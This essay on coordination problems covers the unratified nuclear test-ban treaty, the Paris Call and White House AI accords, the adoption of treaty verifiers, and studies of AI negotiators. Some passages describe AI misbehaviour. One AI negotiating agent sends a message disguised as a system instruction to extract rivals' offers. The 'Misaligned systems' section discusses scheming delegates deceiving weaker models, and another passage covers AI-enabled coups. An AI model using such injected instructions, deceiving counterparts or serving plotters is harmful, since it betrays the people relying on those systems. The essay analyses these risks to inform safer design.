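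By September 24, 2026, thirty years after President Clinton signed the test ban treaty, 188 states had signed it and 179 had ratified it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The treaty was still not in force. A conference declaration published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan counts 35 ratifications among the 44 states whose ratification is required and urges the other nine to ratify. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have done neither. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that Moscow cited the American failure to ratify.

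These states have different motives. India demanded a timetable for nuclear disarmament during the negotiations, which looks like holding out for better terms. Republican opponents in the US Senate preferred no agreement, arguing that the treaty would make it harder to modernise the American arsenal and that other countries would cheat. Russia apparently didn't want to be bound while the United States was not. All nine benefit from other countries' restraint whether or not they ratify.

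Requiring all 44 states to ratify would be a problem even if nearly all of them were willing. If each state had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, all 44 would do so only about 10% of the time. Many of the states also have domestic bodies that can block ratification. The United States needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate to ratify, so 34 senators can stop the treaty from taking effect.

Other treaties set a threshold for ratification without naming the states that must ratify. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications, from any states, and took effect in April 1997. The United States ratified four days before it took effect, and Russia, which had the largest declared stockpile, ratified more than six months after. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals needed only 11 ratifications, but from states that accounted for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption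 in 1986.

| Treaty | Condition for entry into force | Who could block it | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban treaty | All 44 named states ratify | Any of the 44 | No |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any 65 states ratify | No single state | April 1997 |
| Montreal Protocol | 11 states with two-thirds of consumption ratify | States with more than a third of consumption between them | January 1989 |

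The rules were not the only cause of these outcomes. Giving up nuclear tests may have been a bigger sacrifice for the nuclear powers than replacing refrigerants was for anyone. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule, the test-ban treaty would have taken effect long ago, but the United States and China would still not be bound by it.

The strict rule is also meant to assure a nuclear power that it won't be bound while a rival with reactors remains free to test. But the list goes well beyond the states that could defeat that purpose, so some parties are legally required even though the treaty's benefit barely depends on them. Peru's ratification was legally as necessary as Russia's, although a test ban would lose very little without Peru.

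In AI, a rule based on market share could easily lead to the opposite mistake. Suppose that one country has 60% of the world's AI computing power, another has 20%, and a training cap takes effect once countries with two-thirds of the total have ratified it. Only the first country has a veto. If 20% is enough to train the forbidden model, the cap could take effect without the second country, even though that country could defeat it. Counting shares made sense for ozone-depleting chemicals because the damage depended on total emissions.

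### What each remedy gives up

Conditional commitments address the sunk costs directly. As with the mediators that act only once everyone has delegated, the five governments could agree that nobody spends anything until all have signed. If the last one to sign still took half of the surplus of 40, the other four would get 5 each. The agreement could also allow some early spending. If each early joiner has to sink s of its 12 units before the last one signs, it ends up with 5 − s/2, so it breaks even when s is 10, and postponing a sixth of the cost is enough to rescue the agreement.

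The parties lose time by waiting for the last signature. If monitoring equipment takes two years to build and nobody starts before then, the benefit begins two years later than it could have. The last party also keeps its veto, so a government that prefers no agreement can refuse to sign forever and lose nothing. It may still have bargaining power after the agreement enters into force. Members of the test-ban treaty could leave with six months' notice by stating that extraordinary events had jeopardised their supreme interests, and a member can threaten to leave when asking for better terms.

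Side payments can win over a party that really has little to gain. Suppose joining costs each of the five governments 12, and one of them values the system at only 5, so it would lose 7 by joining. The other four would gain 8 each, so they could pay it 7 between them and still keep 6.25 each. However, a government that values the system at 20 can now claim to value it at 5. If three of the five made this claim and insisted on compensation, the other two would have to pay 21 out of a combined gain of 16, and the deal would collapse.

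Lowering the legal threshold helps only if the members can still get the benefit when one is missing. If the monitoring system needs all five, a treaty that takes effect with four would lead those four to spend 48 and get nothing.

The fifth party has less bargaining power if the other four can produce something on their own. Suppose they could get 16 each, or 4 each after their costs. The fifth party's arrival would then add only 24, after its own cost, instead of 88. If it took half of that, it would earn 12 and the early joiners would earn 7 each, compared with a loss of 1 each when they had no alternative. Being able to go ahead without the holdout therefore helps the four even if they never do it. If they do go ahead, they give up the 24, and probably more if the outsider can undermine them.

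Supporters of the test-ban treaty have gone ahead as far as they could. When the Conference on Disarmament couldn't reach the consensus its rules required, they took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote. The treaty's organisation already runs a worldwide monitoring system. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the world has largely kept to an informal ban, and only North Korea has exploded a nuclear device this century. So most of the benefit has come without the last nine ratifications.

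The treaty will bind its members and give them the right to demand on-site inspections only once it is in force. Until then, the informal ban is vulnerable to a change of policy. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that late in 2025 the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing. The United States had not resumed testing by September 2026.

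### The Paris Call

AI diplomacy has mostly avoided giving anyone a veto. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026, at a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted. The countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

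The signatories treated both the membership and the text as unfinished. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the same six countries and ten companies and says the statement remains open to new endorsements. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out one company, Sakana AI. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) call for immediate results on "verification", transparency, incident reporting and risk management, but the same sentence in the Canadian version doesn't mention verification.

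Most of what the signatories promise is useful even if others don't join. They will publish non-sensitive results of safety evaluations in a standard format, and each additional developer that does so adds to what everyone knows. Developers will set up mechanisms to shut down their own models, including during training and internal use. This may prevent an accident at OpenAI even if Google promises nothing, though it can't prevent one at Google. The members will also share information about serious incidents, which doesn't require every developer to take part.

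The Call avoids giving any company a veto, but it does so by including little that depends on a rival's restraint, and it sets no shared risk limits. If OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to stop at some level of capability, Google's absence would have mattered far more, and they might have refused to sign without Google.

It isn't clear that the absentees are holding out. Six weeks earlier, Google and Meta had signed a different document, President Trump's White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, though they attended the White House lunch where other chief executives agreed to it. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) reports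 that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the accord and circulated the draft, and that it has no penalties or timeline.

Microsoft signed in Paris but not in Washington, Google and Meta did the reverse, and OpenAI signed both. This suggests that at least some of the companies object to particular terms or hosts, not to safety commitments in general. They may also be competing over whose text becomes the standard. That would be a fairly mild form of bargaining, since either document can take effect without any particular company.

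An agreement with real limits would probably give the absentees much more leverage. Its drafters would have to decide whether it should bind anyone before the United States and China had joined. If it took effect without them, the early members would restrain themselves while two leading AI powers did not. If it required both to join first, either government could keep it from entering into force, as holdouts have done with the test-ban treaty.

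### Chips, models and irreplaceability

How much a party can demand depends on what the others could do without it. If an arrangement is worth 100 with a particular supplier and 70 with the best substitute, the supplier can't extract more than 30. ASML and TSMC currently have no substitutes, so they and their governments have a strong bargaining position in any system that tracks new AI chips.

Control over chips can also weaken other countries' bargaining power. If the major suppliers refused to sell to non-members, most countries would no longer be required parties to a training cap. The Netherlands, where ASML is based, has already signed the Paris Call.

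This would not work nearly as well against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in California, so the Dutch and American governments can each block something the other needs. China makes some of its own AI chips and already has a large stock of foreign ones.

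A frontier model is a less durable source of bargaining power than an advanced chip factory, which takes years to copy. In June 2026, the Trump administration barred non-Americans from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company had to suspend them for all its customers. Chan (2026) reports in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* that the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, took this as a reason to "build out and diversify". Canada had already announced a plan to help middle powers develop alternatives to the biggest AI companies. Using the leverage gives customers a reason to look for substitutes, and AISI's comparison of open and closed models suggests that these arrive within months for many tasks.

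In a training cap, however, a leading developer is irreplaceable because no one else can hold back on its behalf. Competition doesn't reduce the bargaining power this gives it. If five more companies caught up with the leaders, customers would have more suppliers to choose from, but the cap would need those five companies to agree as well.

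## Building coordination technology and getting it adopted

Extra developers do help a training cap in one way, because any of them could build the monitoring tools it needs and only one has to succeed. But the successful developer can't make rival governments rely on its tools.

Coordination technology goes through four stages before it produces a mutual benefit, and, as with new safety methods, the aggregation rule changes halfway.

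| Stage | Example for a treaty verifier | Who must contribute | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | A method for checking computations without revealing them | Any capable research group | Best-shot |
| Working tool | Equipment and software that inspectors can install | Any capable developer | Best-shot |
| Trust | Each government's experts test the tool and accept it | Every required party | Weakest-link |
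| Mutual use | Each government submits to the tool and accepts its reports | Every required party | Weakest-link |

Research and building a tool make up development, while trust and mutual use make up adoption. Let wⱼ be the date on which developer j would finish a working tool. The tool first exists on date W = min(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ). Suppose party i is ready to start testing it on date sᵢ and needs a period kᵢ to be satisfied. Since nobody can test a tool that doesn't exist, mutual use can't begin before

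maxᵢ [max(W, sᵢ) + kᵢ].

The fastest developer determines when the tool exists, but the slowest required party determines when it becomes useful.

A technology can exist decades before it is used widely enough to deliver its full benefit. A freeze-dried smallpox vaccine that needed no refrigeration existed by the early 1950s, but 63 countries still reported cases in 1959, and the last natural infection came in 1977. Eradication required every country to eliminate the disease, and some couldn't do it without help. Raising the money was difficult even though the benefits were more than 400 times the costs. Unlike a vaccine, which protects each country that uses it, a tool for verifying treaty compliance does little for a government whose rivals won't use it.

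### The case for unilateral acceleration

Forethought is a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. In its *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that people who work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) should do much more to accelerate helpful AI applications. Their examples include automated negotiation, treaty verification and monitoring that protects privacy. They suggest that perhaps 30% of people in the field should make this a focus.

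Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that one group can often accelerate a helpful application by itself, whereas delaying a dangerous one may require consensus. It explains that a breakthrough exists once anyone makes it, but if some investors decide not to pursue one, others may take their place.

Suppose three developers would finish the same application in 12, 18 and 24 months. If the leader speeds up by three months, the application arrives three months earlier. But if the leader delays by a year, the application arrives only six months later, because the second developer finishes in month 18. Delaying the application by a full year requires both the leader and the second developer to wait.

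The example also shows a limit to unilateral acceleration. If the slowest developer cut its time from 24 months to 15, the application would still arrive in month 12. A group that wants to accelerate a tool has to help the leader or overtake it. Even then, the group may only displace work that a company would have done anyway, or the next general-purpose model may make the group's specialised tool obsolete.

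Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recognise these problems but think a temporary lead can still be valuable at a critical time. In a podcast interview about the work, Vaintrob says that AI models often have the abilities a product needs months before anyone builds it. She recalls a 2023 study by the research group Epoch, which found that better fine-tuning, prompting and surrounding software could improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in the computing power used for its initial training. The argument is most convincing for tools that the market neglects. Treaty verification is probably one of them, because it has few customers and most of its benefits go to people who don't pay for it.

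The ease of acting alone is also a danger. Vaintrob acknowledges that the unilateralist's curse applies to acceleration, because the developer most optimistic about a harmful tool can build it without anyone else's agreement. The claim about delay also needs some qualification, because a single supplier can cause a delay by itself if an application depends on it, as advanced chips depend on ASML.

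Forethought also considers acceleration more cooperative, because nearly everyone will support a beneficial application, while attempts to slow down technology create opponents. This seems right for medical research, but a government that opposes a cap on AI training may prefer that nobody build a good verifier, because the government could then no longer refuse the cap by saying that its rivals might cheat.

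### Which capability arrives first

The last part of the argument is that even small speed-ups can matter if they change the order in which capabilities arrive. Suppose a dangerous capability will exist in month 24, and a verifier that would help governments control it will exist in month 26. Speeding up the verifier by three months would make it available in month 23, before the dangerous capability.

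Suppose the verifier is equally likely to arrive at any time from two years before the dangerous capability to two years after it. Speeding up the verifier by three months then has about a 6% chance of making it arrive before the capability instead of after, and speeding it up by a year has a 25% chance. A 6% chance of being ready for a catastrophe is worth a good deal of effort, but the speed-up usually doesn't change which arrives first.

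Adoption is the more serious difficulty. One actor can cause harm as soon as the capability exists, but a verifier protects nobody until every required party uses it. If adoption takes 18 months, the three-month speed-up brings the verifier into use in month 41 instead of month 44. The verifier now exists before the dangerous capability but still comes into use 17 months after it.

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) suggests that people may be able to change the order in which AI affects society, partly by speeding up or slowing down adoption. In one of several paths it compares, AI changes society little until a breakthrough leads rapidly to superintelligence, and governments face it with institutions much like today's. In another, AI first improves how people find information, make decisions and coordinate, so large-scale coordination may become feasible before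 the most dangerous systems exist.

Coordination technology could help a great deal on the second path, but there would be hardly any time to adopt it on the first. Forethought doubts that the first path is likely enough to deserve most of the attention, because technologies rarely make large, sudden jumps and current systems already seem close to being able to transform parts of society. It accepts that adoption can cause real delays, but points out that people can adopt a technology quickly once it is good enough.

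### Does earlier invention bring earlier adoption?

To promote adoption, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend better user interfaces, trusted brands and work to prepare important institutions. They say that people can generally pursue these methods unilaterally. An outside group can build an interface on its own and offer to train a foreign ministry's staff, but it can't make the ministry accept the offer or trust the result.

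Vaintrob returns to this worry several times in the interview. When the host imagines spending years on an impressive AI negotiator, Vaintrob adds that no one is using it. She thinks work on slow-moving institutions is among the things people will most wish they had started earlier.

Evidence from the United States, which would almost certainly have to take part in a training cap, gives her concern some support. Vaintrob's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) notes that private-sector job listings were four times as likely as public-sector ones to be related to AI. The Department of Defense accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts. Other agencies faced slow procurement, old computer systems and a shortage of technical staff, and their employees had little to gain from trying something new. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) finds that adoption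 has since accelerated but remains concentrated in a few large agencies.

These figures are only indirect evidence about a treaty verifier. A president who badly wanted an agreement could give the verifier priority over ordinary software. But Vaintrob warns that agencies rushing to adopt AI in a crisis may cut back on testing and security. If they did this with a verifier, they could miss a way to cheat.

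#### A tool that is ready a year early

Suppose two governments start talks on a training cap in month 18 and settle its terms in month 30. Their experts need 24 months to test the verifier before either government will rely on it. The cap starts once the terms are settled and both governments trust the verifier.

| Testing of the verifier | Cap starts if the tool is ready in month 12 | Cap starts if the tool is ready in month 0 | Gain from the extra year |
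|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with the talks and takes 24 months | Month 42 | Month 42 | None |
| Starts when the tool is ready and takes 24 months | Month 36 | Month 30 | 6 months |
| Starts with the talks and takes 15 months | Month 33 | Month 33 | None |

If testing has to wait for the talks, a tool finished a year early sits unused for a year and a half, and the cap starts no sooner. In that case, shortening the tests from 24 months to 15 helps more than finishing the tool early. If testing can start as soon as the tool is ready, the cap starts six months sooner. It can't start earlier than that because the governments won't have settled the terms.

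If a dangerous capability arrived in month 34, an early tool would get the cap started in time only if testing also began early. Faster testing would be enough even without an early tool.

The schedule assumes the tool doesn't affect when the talks begin. This may be too pessimistic, because a government that doubts whether anyone can verify a cap has little reason to negotiate one. If a working prototype brought the talks forward by six months, the cap in the first row would start in month 36 instead of month 42. Forethought similarly suggests that demonstrating an application's value can attract further investment. So an early tool is worth more if its builders also use it to persuade governments to talk.

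Ordinary commercial work could supply some of the evidence before talks start. An AI auditor might check a company's accounts for an investor, or confirm where a product came from without naming the suppliers. A clean record over several hundred cases would be fairly good evidence that the auditor rarely makes mistakes, but weaker evidence that it would catch records forged by a government, which could put far more effort into forgery than most companies could.

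### Who builds the verifier

Suppose an American company builds an AI inspector for Chinese data centres. American officials may trust its reports, but Chinese officials will worry that it copies secrets or invents violations. If a Chinese company builds it instead, Chinese officials will worry less about their secrets, but American officials will have little reason to believe a clean report. The inspected side has to believe the tool is discreet, and the other side has to believe it is accurate, so technical quality alone won't get both to accept it.

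Vaintrob sketches an arrangement in which the inspecting state uses a system it built itself, and the inspected state can check that the system has erased what it observed. The inspecting state has more reason to believe a report from its own system. The inspected state still has to be sure that no information left the building before it was erased, and that the report contains no hidden message.

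Open code would let both governments look for back doors and run their own tests. Openness works less well for the AI model inside the verifier, because even with a complete copy of its weights, neither government could predict how it will behave in every case. Both sides also need proof that the hardware is running the published version. Openness would also let a cheater test forged records on a private copy until they pass.

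Joint design lets each side's engineers object before the tool is finished, which should shorten the testing period. But the project stops if either government won't assign engineers or withdraws them halfway. A group that builds the tool alone avoids this risk, but it still needs the governments' consent when the time comes to adopt the tool. As a compromise, one group could build an early prototype and leave the parts that handle secrets for the governments to design together.

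A neutral operator, such as an international agency or a company from a third country, could run the verifier for both sides. The operator would need technical skills that few neutral organisations have, and it might still depend on an American or Chinese model. A reader of Forethought's newsletter said that some of these applications depend largely on whether people can trust that models are not subtly biased. The reply agreed that trust was important and suggested testing whether models reason honestly, though its writer expected to learn partly from experience.

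The governments could also each build a verifier and run both on the same records. If each had an independent 5% chance of missing a violation, both would miss it 0.25% of the time. If each also had a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm would rise from 5% to nearly 10%, so the parties would need a way to settle disagreements. The verifiers' errors might not be independent, particularly if both came from similar models. The inspected state would also have to expose its secrets to a machine built by its rival, so this arrangement improves accuracy more than confidentiality.

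### Collusion and coups

Better coordination helps people with harmful aims too. Companies could use a confidential negotiator to fix prices, and criminals could use one to find partners without exposing themselves. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that some tools could help small cliques gain and keep power at everyone else's expense. Tools for making binding commitments could help people extort opponents with credible threats, or commit humanity to choices it later regrets.

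Coups are an especially worrying case. A plotter has traditionally needed many people to cooperate, but Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Confidential coordination technology could also help the remaining human plotters secretly find one another and agree on terms.

Harmful groups may also adopt the technology sooner. Three companies that want to fix prices need only three users, whereas an international agreement may need several governments, each with its own security reviews. But small groups can already coordinate fairly easily by meeting in private. The technology could make a bigger difference to large groups, such as citizens who want to hold a government to account, because it is much harder for them to coordinate today.

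One response is to develop only "defence-favoured" coordination technology, meaning designs that are more useful for protection than for abuse. A system that helps a town reach a decision could publish its reasoning so residents would notice manipulation. A tool that looks for weaknesses in an institution's rules is safer if everyone can use it, because people who want to repair the rules then have the same information as people who want to exploit them. Confidential monitoring is harder to make safe in this way because it is meant to keep some information hidden.

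Supporters of this approach expect the benefits to be large, possibly including the ability of AI developers to slow down together. They also expect someone to build the technology anyway, with less concern for its dangers. That is a good reason to influence its design, but a weaker reason to accelerate it. If a commercial negotiator will arrive next year regardless, its safeguards matter more than whether it arrives a month earlier. There is less commercial demand for treaty verifiers, so deliberately accelerating them could matter more. Even supporters are not yet confident about which designs do more good than harm.

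#### Misaligned systems in the same channels

Another objection is that AI systems could themselves abuse the technology. If AI delegates negotiate for people, settle their disputes and inspect their secrets, a misaligned system (one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend) would have many opportunities to influence those people. So would an outsider who manipulated a delegate.

Supporters reply that manipulation by outsiders is the more urgent problem. They think many of these tools could work with models not much stronger than those of early 2026, whereas a misaligned model would need to be significantly more capable to scheme effectively. Developers could therefore keep using older, cheaper models for coordination even after much stronger ones existed, or run them alongside the newer models and investigate any disagreements. Supporters concede that this would not be enough if serious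 misalignment went unnoticed.

This precaution is reasonable for routine disputes but less reassuring for a complicated treaty, where an older model may disagree only because it has misunderstood the case, or may miss the same deception as the newer one. The attack on Hugging Face also showed that AI systems can use a communication channel for purposes nobody gave them.

Using old models also does not protect against misaligned AI systems outside the coordination system. A capable, misaligned system acting for one party could deceive or exploit the weaker model that represents another. The weaker model might obey its own user perfectly and still agree to terms that a more capable negotiator would have recognised as a trap.

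## Negotiation gains that add up deal by deal

An AI tool that helps two parties negotiate can be useful much sooner than one that verifies a treaty, because nobody outside the deal has to trust it. If a landlord and a tenant use one to find a lease they both prefer, they gain even if every other landlord in the city refuses to use it. The same is true of a laboratory and a cloud company that use one to find better terms for renting computing power.

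If a deal doesn't affect outsiders, its benefit is what the two parties gain. The total benefit is the sum of those gains, so the summation rule applies, with deals in place of parties. A group of 100 companies has 4,950 possible pairs. If one company refuses to use the tool, 4,851 pairs, or 98%, can still use it. If 40 companies refuse, the other 60 still form 1,770 pairs, or 36%. A benefit that requires unanimity would be zero in both cases.

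### Whose consent each tool needs

An AI adviser suggests moves to one party, who decides whether to use them. An AI delegate bargains for its user and can accept a deal without asking first. A shared AI mediator hears both parties in confidence and proposes terms to them.

| Tool | Who must agree to use it | Who accepts the deal | If the other side won't use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Its user | Both parties | The user still gets advice |
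| A delegate on each side | Each user, for their own delegate | The delegates, within their users' limits | One delegate can bargain with a willing person |
| Shared mediator | Both parties | Both parties | They negotiate without it |

In one proposed design, people tell their delegates openly what they want, and the delegates negotiate through a neutral mediating system. Each delegate then returns with a proposal and explains how hard it would be to get more. Supporters think groups could already try this on small matters, such as office temperature, but that high-stakes negotiations need better security than anyone can offer today.

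The adviser needs the least consent, and people seem to like it best, but it may also do the least good. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. In one game they had access to an adviser, in another a delegate, and in a third a coach that commented on their plans. The adviser was preferred by 44% of people and the delegate by 19%. Only access to delegates seemed to raise a group's total gain, from 54% of the possible maximum without AI to about 62%, and this is weak evidence because the improvement is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. One likely reason the adviser did not help more is that people changed 29% of the offers it recommended, more often making the trades smaller than larger.

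People may also treat AI delegates worse than they treat each other. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people bargained over 12 points in groups of three. The screen labelled some players as AI, although all were human. In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18% less per round. The gap was nearly the same when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person, so someone who sends a delegate may lose part of what it gains for them.

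### Trading across issues

Many joint gains come from issues that the parties value differently. Suppose a laboratory and a cloud company have settled the price of computing power but not the start date or the length of the contract. The table shows how much each party values getting its way on each issue.

| Party | Start date | Contract length |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 80 | 20 |
| Cloud company | 20 | 80 |

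If the laboratory and the company meet halfway on both the start date and the length, each gets 50. If the laboratory chooses the start date and the company chooses the length, each gets 80.

More generally, let x be how far the laboratory gets its way on the start date, from 0 to 1, and let y be the same for the contract length. The laboratory gets 80x + 20y and the company gets 20(1 − x) + 80(1 − y), so their total is 100 + 60(x − y). The total is highest when x is 1 and y is 0, which means the laboratory gets the start date it wants and the company gets the contract length it wants. Negotiators call this kind of trade logrolling.

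The parties may still miss it, because revealing their priorities is risky. Once the company knows how badly the laboratory wants an early start, it can demand an extra payment of 29 for it. The laboratory then ends up with 51, barely more than it would have got by meeting halfway, while the company gets 109. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) explain that both sides share the gains from disclosure but only the discloser bears the risk of exploitation. People also overlook easy gains. Yang and Nyarko cite a review of 32 studies in which negotiators who wanted the same outcome on an issue failed to get it in one in five agreements.

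The proposed solution is to bring in an AI mediator after the parties have made a deal. A buyer who urgently needs a product will hide the deadline while negotiating the price, but can safely reveal it once the price is fixed. The mediator interviews each side privately and proposes a new agreement, which replaces the old one only if both accept.

Yang and Nyarko tested this in January 2026 with pairs of people who negotiated the sale of a fictional web domain. Of the 75 pairs that reached a deal and then used the mediator, 65 accepted its proposal. The price stayed the same in 73 of the 75 proposals. Most changes added practical terms the parties had left out, such as when to pay and who would handle the transfer. People with access to the mediator rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for people without it.

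Some of that difference may come from the attention people received in the interview, which the comparison group didn't have. The experiment also measured satisfaction, not what the new terms were worth. Still, the acceptance rate is much higher than older software achieved. In one study that Yang and Nyarko cite, only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal improved it. That software relied on preferences the parties had stated before negotiating, and the parties had to reopen the bargaining themselves.

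An earlier AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, dealt with differences of opinion instead of contracts. Tessler and colleagues reported in 2024 that it collected the private views of people who disagreed and drafted statements for the whole group. According to Yang and Nyarko, participants preferred its statements to a human mediator's, and the groups moved closer to agreement. But nobody had to pay anyone or reveal a lowest acceptable price, so the study is limited evidence about bargaining.

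### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

A mediator that arrives after a deal can't help parties who never reach one. In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that some of these failures are unavoidable. Their theorem concerns one buyer and one seller, each of whom knows privately what the item is worth to them. As *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (2026) notes, it applies when nobody can be sure in advance that a trade would be worthwhile. Segal-Halevi and Hassidim (2017), in *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices*, list four properties that no procedure can then combine:

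1. Neither party expects to lose by taking part.
2. The procedure needs no money from outside.
3. Each party does best by being honest.
4. The parties trade whenever the item is worth more to the buyer than to the seller.

A simple attempt to get all four shows the difficulty. A mediator could remove the incentive to lie by charging the buyer the seller's stated value for the item and paying the seller the buyer's stated value. Neither can then get a better price by misstating their own value. But if the item is worth 70 to the buyer and 40 to the seller, the buyer pays 40 and the seller receives 70, so the mediator loses 30. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure avoids the problem.

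The loss can be considerable. If each party's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the best procedure without a subsidy lets them trade only when the buyer's value is at least 25 higher than the seller's. It captures 84% of the possible gains but misses 44% of the worthwhile trades. The parties can reach this limit by naming prices at the same time and trading at the midpoint if the buyer's is higher. A buyer who values the item at 60 then offers about 48 and a seller who values it at 40 asks for about 52, so they don't trade and lose a possible gain of 20.

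Better AI can reduce other causes of failure, such as poor arithmetic, fatigue, and slow searches through hundreds of possible contracts, but it can't remove the incentive to misstate a value. A perfectly loyal delegate would understate what its buyer is willing to pay, because that serves the buyer. Supporters of AI mediators accept this and hope to design systems in which lying rarely helps, or in which it is hard to tell when it would help.

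The theorem has exceptions. If everyone knows that the buyer's value is above 60 and the seller's is below 40, a fixed price of 50 always works. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that efficient trade is also possible if the parties are risk-averse enough, or if their wealth affects their choices strongly enough. And a confidential AI inspector could verify some private facts, such as a supplier's production costs, though it would have much more trouble verifying how badly a government wants a treaty.

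### AI negotiators in practice

For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues held a tournament in which people wrote instructions for AI agents that then negotiated with one another. The agents bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. They all used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so the differences between them came from their instructions. The agents completed over 180,000 negotiations in total, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

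Agents with warm, friendly instructions reached more deals. In the rental and job negotiations, which allowed trades across issues, they also earned more points for themselves and created more joint value, but they tended to get a smaller share of each deal they reached. Dominant agents got more from each deal but created less joint value. An agent told that only winning mattered often failed because the others walked away. One of the researchers, Jared Curhan, cautions in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side's alternatives are too poor for it to walk away.

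The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared systematically before every negotiation, working out its priorities and the point at which it should walk away. Another successful agent sent its counterparts a message disguised as a system instruction, which told them to list their offers, from the opening one to the best and final, and promised that it wouldn't see the answers. A delegate that falls for this gives away the information its user most needs to protect.

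#### Weaker models and unnoticed losses

People who delegate negotiations to weaker models can lose money. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and homes. It compared negotiations between two copies of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, with negotiations in which one side used a weaker model. Buyers with weaker models paid about 2% more, and sellers with weaker models earned about 9.5% less. The smallest model also exceeded its buyer's budget about 12% of the time.

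Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 trial in which Claude agents represented 69 employees in an office marketplace for real belongings. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking anyone for approval. In parallel test runs, Anthropic secretly gave some people a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, instead of Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65 and Haiku sold the same one for $38.

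The people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice, and rated their deals almost exactly as fair as the others did. The employees volunteered and the stakes were small, but the result is still worrying because people who don't notice a loss have no reason to switch to a better delegate.

These price differences don't add to the total benefit, because the buyer pays the seller's extra $2.68. If both sides upgrade, much of the advantage cancels out. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. This looks more like a joint gain, although some of those deals may have displaced deals others would have made. A better negotiator therefore benefits its user more than it benefits society, and that private advantage gives everyone a strong reason to get one.

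#### Capability and bargaining style

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between AI agents over supply contracts. The buyer knew the demand for the product and the seller didn't. The agents agreed 98.9% of the time, but took about three rounds on average, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25. If delay is costly, the extra rounds wasted 21–34% of the possible gains. The weakest group of models accepted a loss-making contract in 19.2% of negotiations, and the strongest group never did.

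The high rate of agreement is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which applies only when both sides have private information. The more capable model did not always get the better deal. Alibaba's strongest model, Qwen, was the weakest seller when it negotiated against top models from other companies.

Most of these experiments used models that are now well out of date. Current models probably make fewer basic errors, such as exceeding a budget, but the gap between users could persist as long as some have better models than others. MIT Sloan reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already have AI agents negotiate with suppliers. A retailer can begin with whichever suppliers are willing, without waiting for its competitors.

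### When capable delegates deadlock

A delegate can gain an advantage by being unable to compromise. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites the economist Thomas Schelling's point that people can benefit from having someone with different incentives bargain for them. Suppose an item is worth 80 to a buyer and 30 to a seller. If the seller's delegate can never go below 60, the buyer does best to pay 60. But if the buyer's delegate also can never go above 50, there is no deal, and the buyer and seller miss out on a joint gain of 50.

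The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that delegates can also deadlock because they have different ideas of a fair deal. Suppose one plan gives the first party 10 and the second 4, another gives each party 6, and failure to agree gives both nothing. If one delegate accepts only the plan with the highest total and the other accepts only equal shares, both parties get nothing, although each would have been better off with either plan. Refusing an unfair offer can still be sensible, because a delegate known to accept anything would be easy to exploit.

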